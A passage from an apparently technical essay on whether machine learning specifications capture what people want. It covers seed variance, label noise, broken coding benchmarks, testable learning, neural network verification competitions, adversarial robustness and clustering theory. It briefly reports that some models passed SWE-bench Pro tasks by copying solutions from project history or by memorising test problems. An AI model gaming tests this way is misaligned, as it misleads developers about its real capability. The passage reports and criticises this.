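| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on corrupted images. On ObjectNet, the spread for ResNet-50 was only about twice that on comparable ImageNet photographs, while for BiT it was about five times.

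Copies of a network do not provide the independent versions that a voting scheme needs. If two ResNet-50 copies made their mistakes independently, exactly one would be right on about 37% of ordinary images, so they would disagree at least that often. They actually disagreed on 16%, so they made many of the same mistakes.

The medical results are more directly relevant to use but come from less data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting point of the final stage. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment with skin conditions, they found that chance could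 explain most of the variation between skin types, and they describe the one apparent exception as exploratory.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same pattern in newer systems. It compares six copies of a speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates differed by up to 0.04 percentage points on held-back recordings from the training source, and by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from elsewhere. Harder recordings explain part of the increase, since the copies also differed more on a difficult test set from the original source, but the paper attributes most of it to the change of source. Three copies with a decoder four times the size differed by up to 0.06 points on recordings from the training source and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

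Variation between seeds also matters when researchers claim that one method beats another, because two models trained by the same method with different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to a statistical model of comparisons in medical imaging. Its preliminary simulations show that this variation increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better.

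D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check for a required behaviour that ordinary test data don't measure. Developers can compare results between groups of patients, test the model on images from a new camera, or change one detail of an input and see whether the answer changes. Each stress test adds one requirement to a partial specification, so it can reveal only differences that somebody thought to check.

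### What the loss leaves out

Even with the right distribution, a low expected loss guarantees only what the loss function measures. The loss function can weigh two kinds of mistake wrongly, as with the spam filters, and it may not penalize contradictions between a model's answers.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* gives an example about diabetes risk. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five, because anyone who develops it within five years has also done so within ten. The researchers trained separate models for each period from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a large health study. With neural networks and with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, the predictions for over 99% of patients broke this rule at least once. With logistic regression and random forests, the figure was around 20%. Random forests had the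 worst score at five years and the fewest violations, so choosing the model with the best score would not have solved the problem. The loss for each period compares a prediction only with what happened to the patient, not with the predictions for other periods.

The paper also describes tests of six video models on road scenes, with 243 logical rules about which labels can go together. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the models used to assign labels. The paper acknowledges that the diabetes predictions would probably do limited harm in practice, but a car that acts on a light it has labelled both red and green could cause a crash.

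Changing the loss also changes the margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality in the form above requires losses between 0 and 1. If the developers of the spam filter assign a loss of 20 to a blocked genuine message and 1 to a missed advertisement, the range of losses becomes twenty times as wide, and so does the margin. With 10,000 messages, the margin on the average loss grows from 0.014 to 0.27.

### When the expected answers are wrong

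Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong. Model A makes a true mistake on 2% of cases, and its mistakes have no connection with the wrong labels. The test counts A as wrong when A errs and the label is right, or when A is right and the label is wrong. Its measured error is

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%.

Model B has learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes exactly, so its measured error is zero even though it is wrong on 5% of cases. The test therefore ranks the worse model first. Testing on more examples labelled in the same way would only make developers more certain of that ranking.

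For programming tasks, the expected answer is usually a set of tests that the new code must pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that SWE-bench gives a system a codebase and a description of a problem, and asks for a change that fixes it. The tests act as the oracle. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original benchmark, and AI developers came to report scores on it as a standard measure of progress.

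In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, since models often failed the problems examined, but about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty even if every other problem were sound. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong code, because models tend to pass those problems.

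OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This violates the condition that test examples play no part in building the model, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI used an automated process to review the tasks and the models' attempts at them, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right for the public tasks, only about 70% of them are sound, and a model that solved all of those would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

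A model could do this by guessing an unstated detail, remembering it from training, or finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. When developers also use such tests as a reward during training, the tests' faults can affect what the model learns.

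The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the full benchmark, with a lower estimate of 15–24% of tasks being unsolvable. Some tests required a class (a named unit of code) to have the exact name the original programmers chose, although the task description did not give it. The two estimates may differ partly because the audits counted different things as faults. To decide whether a test is too strict, an auditor has to judge what the task description reasonably required, and there is no reference answer to check that judgement against.

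### Testing an assumption about the data

Theorists have looked for ways to check some of these assumptions instead of trusting them. One approach, testable learning, checks assumptions that a learning algorithm makes about its training inputs.

Many fast algorithms come with a guarantee only if the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The guarantee is usually agnostic, which means that it allows for labels that no model in a chosen class H can match perfectly. It promises a model h whose expected loss satisfies

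R(h) ≤ min R(H) + ε,

where min R(H) is the lowest expected loss that any model in H can achieve. One well-studied class consists of halfspaces, which draw a flat boundary through the space of inputs and give one answer on each side. A spam filter that blocks a message when its weighted word total exceeds a threshold is a halfspace.

A user could try to test whether the data are Gaussian before running the algorithm. But no finite sample can establish that an arbitrary distribution is close to Gaussian in the usual strict sense, as *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, avoid this obstacle by testing only the properties that the algorithm needs. They pair each learning algorithm with a tester and set two conditions:

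- whatever the distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner then returns a model that breaks the guarantee;
- if the data really do follow the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

Without the second condition, a tester that rejected everything would qualify, much as the program that always returns an empty list met the first sorting specification.

For halfspaces, the tester estimates the data's low-degree moments, which are averages of individual coordinates and of products of a few coordinates. It accepts if they are close to a Gaussian's. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that when these moments match, simple polynomials approximate halfspaces well, even if the data differ from a Gaussian in other ways. The learner then fits such a polynomial to the labels. For n-dimensional inputs, the tester and learner together take time of about n raised to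 the power 1/ε⁴, ignoring smaller factors. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², which matches the exponent of the best ordinary algorithms.

Some assumptions take much longer to test. For convex sets (regions without dents or holes), a known algorithm learns from Gaussian data in time exponential in roughly √n. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time exponential in n. So no general method can turn every fast learning algorithm into one that also checks its own assumption quickly.

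When the tester accepts, the user can trust that the model is close to the best in H on the distribution that supplied the data. The theory still assumes the examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. The tester doesn't check whether a hospital will later use a different camera, or whether the labels are true. If many labels are wrong, even the best model in H can be a poor one. *Testable Testing* (2026) cites later work that extends the approach to distribution shift and to assumptions about label noise.

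### Checking a model that somebody else trained

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who claims to have collected good data and offers a model with 80% accuracy. A buyer can check the 80% with a few thousand examples of her own, but it is much harder for her to find out whether another model of the same kind could have reached 95%.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the seller of a model to prove to a buyer that it performs nearly as well as the best model in its class. The seller and buyer exchange messages, and the buyer also draws labelled examples. An honest seller with a good model should succeed with high probability, and a dishonest seller should almost never get a bad model accepted, even with unlimited computing power. The method is worthwhile if the buyer needs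 much less data to check the model than to train one herself.

If the buyer already knows that some model in the class makes no mistakes, she needs no proof from the seller. She can measure the error of the seller's model on her own examples and check whether it is close to zero. Otherwise she needs evidence about min R(H), the lowest error in the class, which depends on every model in the class, including those nobody has built.

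The seller can sometimes provide this evidence in a short message. Suppose the class contains every rule that calls a patient ill when a blood reading exceeds some cutoff. The seller claims that 10% of all patients are ill with readings below 50, and that another 10% are healthy with readings above 60. A cutoff below 50 wrongly flags all of those healthy patients, and a cutoff of 50 or higher misses all of those ill patients, so every rule in the class is wrong at least 10% of the time. The buyer can check the two percentages on a small sample. If they hold, a model with an 11% error rate is within one percentage point of the best rule in the class.

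Goldwasser and colleagues extend this argument to rules with d separate cutoffs. The number of examples the buyer needs grows roughly with √d, while the number needed to learn such a rule grows with d. With 10,000 cutoffs, the buyer needs on the order of 100 examples rather than 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The guarantee is looser here, since the accepted model may have up to twice the lowest possible loss, plus ε. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which checking takes about as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds methods for more classes of functions with yes-or-no inputs, but these are still far simpler than a network that recognises pedestrians.

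Cryptographic methods can prove that the seller ran the promised training program, but that would not be enough, because the seller may have used skewed data or the training may have produced a poor model. An interactive proof instead tests the trained model on the buyer's distribution, so a hospital can draw the examples from its own patients and avoid relying on the seller's data. The hospital still has to choose a suitable class of models and loss, and find someone who can label the examples correctly.

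## What can be proved about a supervised neural network, and is it what was wanted?

A test score gives only an average, but a verifier can establish a fact about every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the task with two conditions on a trained network f. The precondition Φ picks out the inputs of interest, and the postcondition Ψ states what the output must be like. (In the scheme of Seshia and colleagues, Φ was the whole property.) The verifier has to decide whether

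for every input x, if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(f(x)) holds.

A counterexample is an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ.

After training, the network's weights are fixed, so it computes an exact mathematical function, f. People can prove theorems about f without defining "pedestrian", but they need that definition to state the theorem they most want, which is that f identifies pedestrians correctly.

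### Local robustness

The commonest substitute is local robustness, the property that a model's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Alberti and colleagues write it as

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

Here x is a particular input, such as one photograph from a test set, and ε is the radius. The distance ‖x − x′‖ is often the largest change to any single number in the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 means each number can go up or down by at most two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. With five permitted values for each, the region contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, which is far too many to test.

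Interest in robustness grew after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to an input too small to see could make accurate networks give different answers. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data.

The definition of robustness doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that labels every photograph "pedestrian" is perfectly robust but useless, like the sorting program that returns an empty list. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network gives the right label and a verifier proves that no change within the radius alters it.

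### How a verifier proves a bound

Many networks are built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A very small network of this kind is

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

Suppose Φ requires x to lie between −1 and 1, and Ψ requires f(x) ≥ 0. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each step:

- x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2];
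- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1];
- the difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0], which is [−1, 2].

This does not prove the property, which is nevertheless true, because the interval includes negative numbers. A value of −1 would require the first term to be 0, which happens only at x = −1, and the second term to be 1, which happens only at x = 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x.

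One remedy is to split the inputs at 0 and repeat the calculation on each half. For x in [−1, 0], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so the difference lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], the first term lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so the difference lies in [0, 2]. Neither interval contains a negative number, which proves the property. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound and, if it is too loose, divides the problem and repeats the calculation on each part.

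A better bound can avoid the split. Instead of two fixed numbers, the verifier can keep straight lines that depend on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. So

f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2,

which is at least 0 throughout the range. For an upper bound on f, the verifier needs a line below ReLU(x), and αx works for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the result is f(x) ≤ 2, and with α = 1 it is f(x) ≤ 1, the true maximum. Leading tools search for good slopes automatically and split only when the best lines they find are still too loose.

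Splitting can require a lot of computation. Each ReLU unit whose input may be positive or negative creates two cases, so 300 such units could create 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A good bound often settles a huge number of combinations at once, but nobody knows how to guarantee this. When Φ and Ψ consist of linear inequalities, deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but an algorithm that could always find one quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method.

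Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers that includes such problems in disguise. One benchmark turns logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "a or b or not c" can then become

1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

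which is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and is 1 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. To exclude values in between, the network can compute a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1, and positive between them. A verifier that looks for an input where every clause equals 1 and every such penalty equals 0 is looking for a way to make the formula true. The benchmark's formulas have up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 instances. NP-completeness limits what a tool can promise for every network, and many particular networks are much easier.

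### Aircraft and photographs

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is the oldest benchmark in the field. Its 45 networks each have 300 ReLU units and take five inputs that describe the distance and angles between two aircraft and their speeds. Each network scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and "clear of conflict". The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

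The engineers who designed the software could write properties by hand. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards this one. Here Φ is a range for each of the five inputs, and Ψ requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not be the lowest. One of the inputs is an angle, so "directly ahead" becomes a range of angles.

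The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 instances. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per instance and did not finish some. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per instance. They proved that the property holds in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample describes a specific encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can ask whether the network's advice was dangerous.

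Property 3 still leaves most of the behaviour unspecified, including which way to turn. It covers only a single piece of advice, so showing that the aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter would also require a model of how they move.

Similar properties exist for other physical systems. In one benchmark, networks predict how to run an electrical grid, and the properties limit how far the predictions may violate known constraints. For example, the power at each junction must balance, and no line may carry more than its limit. The winning tool proved 62 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples to six others.

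Nobody can write "a person is in the road" as ranges of pixel values. Local robustness instead starts from an image x that a person has already labelled and extends that label to nearby images. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, specifications should cover the inputs that a network will actually receive in use. Usually nobody can define those inputs mathematically, so people approximate them with a small region around each example in the data.

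### VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track added six benchmarks with 245 instances. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed seven tools and 16 regular benchmarks.

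The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 regular instances, or 94%, where solving an instance means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. It proved 1,982 properties, 59% of the total, and found 1,182 counterexamples. It solved all 1,080 instances from a single benchmark of small text classifiers and 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
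|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Object photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image network (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, while the vision transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The people who propose benchmarks also choose how difficult to make them, and for CIFAR-100 they removed images that a simpler method could already verify. The percentages therefore measure progress on selected problems and do not predict how often a verifier would succeed on a network from industry.

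Judging by the proposers' descriptions, 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks concern some form of robustness around a given input, and they contain about two-thirds of the instances. Three more mix robustness with other properties or have no description. The others include controllers, databases and artificial problems designed to test the verifiers.

The robustness property in the text benchmark only approximates its purpose. The benchmark's proposers wanted classifiers to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, however the user words the question. They generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property requires the classifier to give the same answer throughout the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample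 might be something nobody could type. A user might also choose a wording that falls outside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between the real problem and the numbers given to the network the embedding gap.

The verifiers are programs too, and they sometimes give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

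The organisers count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs would go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold and received full marks, although no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. ACT may well be right, but a program that answered "holds" for every property would have scored the same. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that other software can check.

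### Rounding

Most verifiers model a network as using exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round the numbers when they run it. Rounding makes the result depend on details such as the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. The output of the small network above is never negative, but it is exactly 0 at x = −1. A counterexample would need f(x) < 0, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges would accept any x where f(x) < 0.0001, including x = −1. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another submitted an accepted counterexample, because the counterexample only had to violate a slightly different property.

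In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input conditions exactly. They ran the network on each one with a fixed version of standard software and checked the output. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still received full points, but the judges could not use its answer to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so a borderline case may count as a counterexample on one computer and not on another.

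Some tools, such as PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, can account for rounding in their bounds. The network that a tool verifies may also differ from the one that people use. Alberti and colleagues note that developers often rescale inputs in separate code before the network receives them. A proof that leaves out this step applies to a different program from the one in use.

### A correct proof with the wrong specification

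Rounding affects cases at the very edge of a property. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger failure in a network whose proof was sound. Other researchers had trained the network on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. It had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4, meaning that for 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed the right label as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4.

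Most earlier researchers looked for small changes that alter a network's answer without altering what people see. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, changes within the radius that make people see a different digit but leave the network's answer the same. For each test image, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, trying small rotations and shifts, and then used that image to alter the original within the radius. They made 100 images this way. One of the researchers made another 50 by hand, in an image editor that kept the changes within the radius.

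Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered ones. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label. At radius 0.4, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded. At radius 0.3, 21% and 26% did.

The certified network gave the original label to 96% of the automated images at radius 0.4, so it behaved as proved. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on six of the 50 hand-made images (12%).

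The proof was valid because it concerned only the network's answer. For each certified image x with label y, it established that

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 0.4, then f(x′) = y.

People wanted a robust network to classify the altered images correctly too. Meeting the specification guarantees this only if every image within 0.4 of a "3" still looks like a "3". This is what Zave and Jackson call a domain assumption, and it was false. If an image within the radius has become a "5", a network that meets the specification must misclassify it. A proof that covered more of the test images would have guaranteed more such mistakes.

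The 12% does not estimate how the network would do on ordinary handwriting, because somebody made those images to change the label. The experiment is also small, but it shows that the failure was not limited to one network. Tramèr and colleagues tested other networks on the automated images at radius 0.4 that people had relabelled. A network without special training matched people's labels on 51% of them, one trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 matched on 16%, and a third, built to be robust by a different method, matched on 8%. When they trained a series of networks to resist larger and larger changes, the match with people's labels fell.

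A network can ignore such large changes and still score well on the MNIST test because the digits are centred and tidy, and few images lie between one digit and another. The network can therefore rely on features, such as the number of bright pixels, that predict the label within MNIST but have little to do with what makes a digit an "8". Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but the networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the one without special training.

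Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved robustness at such large radii. They argue that the same conflict will appear elsewhere, and cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. They did not repeat the full experiment on photographs.

### Why no distance measure solves the problem

Tramèr and colleagues prove that replacing the pixel distance with one that matches human judgement is no easier than the original task. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different label.

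Anyone with an aligned distance for digits could build a perfect classifier from ten labelled images, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The classifier would give each new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a "3", alignment guarantees that the example "3" is closer than the other nine. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define an aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

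The lemma proves that a robustness specification that exactly captured human judgement would already solve the task, a difficulty that *Testing Deep Neural Networks* had noted.

If the distance is not aligned, then for some images no radius is right. Let x₂ be the closest image to x with a different label, and let x₁ be an image with the same label as x but farther from x than x₂ is. If the radius is too small to include x₂, the specification does not cover x₁, so the network may get x₁ wrong. If the radius is large enough to include x₁, it also includes x₂, and the specification requires the network to give x₂ the wrong label.

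### Small radii and partial properties

Although the lemma rules out a specification that captures everything people mean by similar, a specification can still use a radius so small that nobody would see a difference. The domain assumption is then true, and a proof of robustness establishes something people want. A counterexample is also informative, because if the network gives different labels to two photographs that look identical, at least one label is wrong, whatever the full definition of "pedestrian" might be.

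Whether a radius is small enough depends on how people judge the images, so developers can check it with a study like the one on MNIST. A radius that is small enough for one image may be too large for another, since a change that is harmless on a large object could hide a small one.

Even small radii are hard to certify. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to be easy to verify. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs in 10 and 200 categories, respectively. The table shows one network design at three settings.

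| Photographs | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The network used at radius 8/255 labels only 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, so its developers gave up considerable ordinary accuracy for the proof. At 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, and the network may also be robust on some of those. Even the larger radius, about 0.03, is far below the 0.4 used for MNIST.

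Small regions also leave out most of the variation in real photographs. One competition benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Rain, a different lens or a pedestrian in a long coat would change the photograph far more. Each proof applies only to the region around a particular test image. The share of certified images can be used to estimate what share of new photographs the network would handle robustly, but that estimate depends on the test data, like any other test score.

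Tramèr and colleagues further object that even networks they trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network on the images altered by 0.3 or more. This does not weaken a proof at the smaller radius, because the new mistakes lie outside it. But developers who train for a small-radius certificate may make the network worse elsewhere, and the certificate will not show it. The reply therefore holds if developers treat robustness as one requirement among several, but not if they take higher certified accuracy as a sign that the network is better in general.

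Properties such as those for ACAS Xu are just as incomplete, but they have a firmer basis because engineers derived them from the system's purpose. This makes a violation easier to connect to possible harm.

### Richer properties

Researchers have begun to write properties that do not depend on a list of test images. Global robustness requires similar answers for every pair of nearby inputs. Taken literally, this is impossible for any useful classifier. Somewhere on the way from a "3" to a "5" the label has to change, and two images just on either side of that point can be as close together as anyone likes. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a version that makes an exception for such borderline cases. It can be written as

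for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the network's confidence at x is at least κ, then f(x′) = f(x).

The property also covers images of random static that no camera would produce, so a counterexample may not matter in practice. Because the property does not involve true labels, a network can satisfy it and still misclassify images with high confidence.

To check such a property, a verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving properties to verifiers, could not express this directly because it could refer to only one run of one network. It was also so wordy that a robustness property written in one line of mathematics could take a couple of thousand lines. Some benchmark proposers worked around the language's limits by building part of the specification into the network. In the power-grid benchmark, extra layers calculate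 how far each prediction violates the physical constraints, because the language had no sines or cosines.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can refer to several networks or several runs of the same network. Every regular benchmark that year came with a version in the new language, and four benchmarks in the extended track were available only in that language. The winning tool solved all 200 instances in those four benchmarks.

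CAISAR, a platform by Alberti and colleagues, instead lets people write a property in a richer language and translates it for nine existing verifiers. For example, a verifier that handles only single networks can bound the difference between networks f and g if they are first combined into one network that computes f(x) − g(x). CAISAR makes such changes automatically. It can also express properties of a chain, in which one network's output, with some added error, becomes the input to another. Vehicle, a language with similar aims, can pass a proved property of a network to the proof checker Agda for use in a proof about a larger system.

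These languages let people state more of what they want, but someone still has to decide whether a property is the right one to require. One of the new benchmarks in 2026 tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning roughly that their output moves in a consistent direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 instances. The networks may be flawed, or monotonicity may be a property that a good collision-avoidance system should not have. Deciding which is true requires someone who knows how aircraft should avoid each other.

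## What can be checked in unsupervised learning, where no right answers are given?

Suppose eight machines in a factory made 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 faulty parts last week. Dividing them into two groups of similar machines is called clustering. Nobody has labelled the machines with the correct groups, so developers cannot count wrong answers as they would for a supervised model. They have to choose a criterion for a good grouping.

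One common criterion, used in k-means, is the total squared distance from each number to the mean of its group. The group {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} has mean 2 and contributes 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The group {5, 6, 10} has mean 7 and contributes 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, for a total of 24. Putting 10 in its own group gives a total of 28. In the best grouping, every number is in the group with the nearer mean, so the groups can't overlap and there are only seven places to split the eight numbers. From left to right, these splits give totals of 53.7, 40.5, 31.2, 25.75, 24, 25.5 and 28, so 24 is the minimum.

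Another criterion is to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. The gap between 6 and 10 is 4 and every other gap is 1, so the best grouping is now {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {10}. Each grouping is provably optimal for its own criterion. Each criterion is also a complete formal specification, which no one has for pedestrians, but the proofs are no reason to prefer one grouping to the other.

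Checking against the criterion can still expose mistakes. The usual k-means program assigns each number to the nearest mean, recalculates the means, and repeats until nothing changes. If it starts with means of 3 and 10, it puts 0 to 6 in one group and 10 in the other. Those groups again have means of 3 and 10, so the program stops at a total of 28, which is above the minimum.

The squared-distance criterion also cannot determine how many groups there should be. With three groups, the best total falls to 7, which two different groupings achieve, and with eight groups it falls to 0. Amrani, Lúcio and Bibal (2018), in *ML + FV = ♡?*, a survey of machine learning in formal verification, conclude that whether three clusters are better than five depends on the problem, and that a human makes the final judgement of quality.

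### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might hope to list the properties that any sensible clustering method should have and see which methods remain. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that three plausible properties already rule out every method. He considers a function f that takes the distances d between two or more points and returns a grouping of them, f(d). The conditions are:

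- **Scale-Invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the grouping, so it makes no difference whether someone measures in miles or kilometres.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping of the points, there are some distances for which f returns it.
- **Consistency:** if someone shrinks distances within the groups that f returned, and stretches distances between them, f returns the same groups again.

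The conflict appears with the two most extreme groupings. By Richness, there are distances d₁ for which f puts all the points in one group, and distances d₀ for which it puts every point in its own group. Let a be the smallest distance in d₁. If no distance exceeds a, then by Consistency f must return one group, because changing d₁ to these distances can only shrink distances within that group. Let b be the largest distance in d₀. If every distance is at least b, then f must put every point in its own group, because changing d₀ to these distances can only increase distances between groups.

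Any set of distances can be multiplied by a number small enough that none exceeds a, in which case f returns one group. The same distances can also be multiplied by a number large enough that all are at least b, in which case f puts every point in its own group. Scale-Invariance requires f to return the same grouping in both cases, but the two groupings differ.

The proof uses only trivial groupings, but no longer requiring f to be able to return them does little to solve the problem, because Kleinberg also proves a stronger result. If f satisfies Scale-Invariance and Consistency, none of its possible answers can be a subdivision of another. A function that sometimes returns {1, 2} and {3, 4} therefore cannot return {1, 2}, {3} and {4} for any distances.

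Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg demonstrates this with single linkage, a method that joins the closest points first and continues until some stopping rule applies:

- A rule that stops at two groups separates the machine with 10 faults from the rest. It violates Richness, because it can never return three groups.
- A rule that joins only points at most 3 apart gives the same answer. It violates Scale-Invariance, because if every machine made ten times as many faults, each would end up alone.
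- A rule that joins only points within 30% of the largest distance avoids that problem but violates Consistency. For the points 0, 4 and 10 the limit is 3, so all three stay apart. If the last point moves to 100, the limit becomes 30 and the points 0 and 4 join, although the only change was to move groups further apart.

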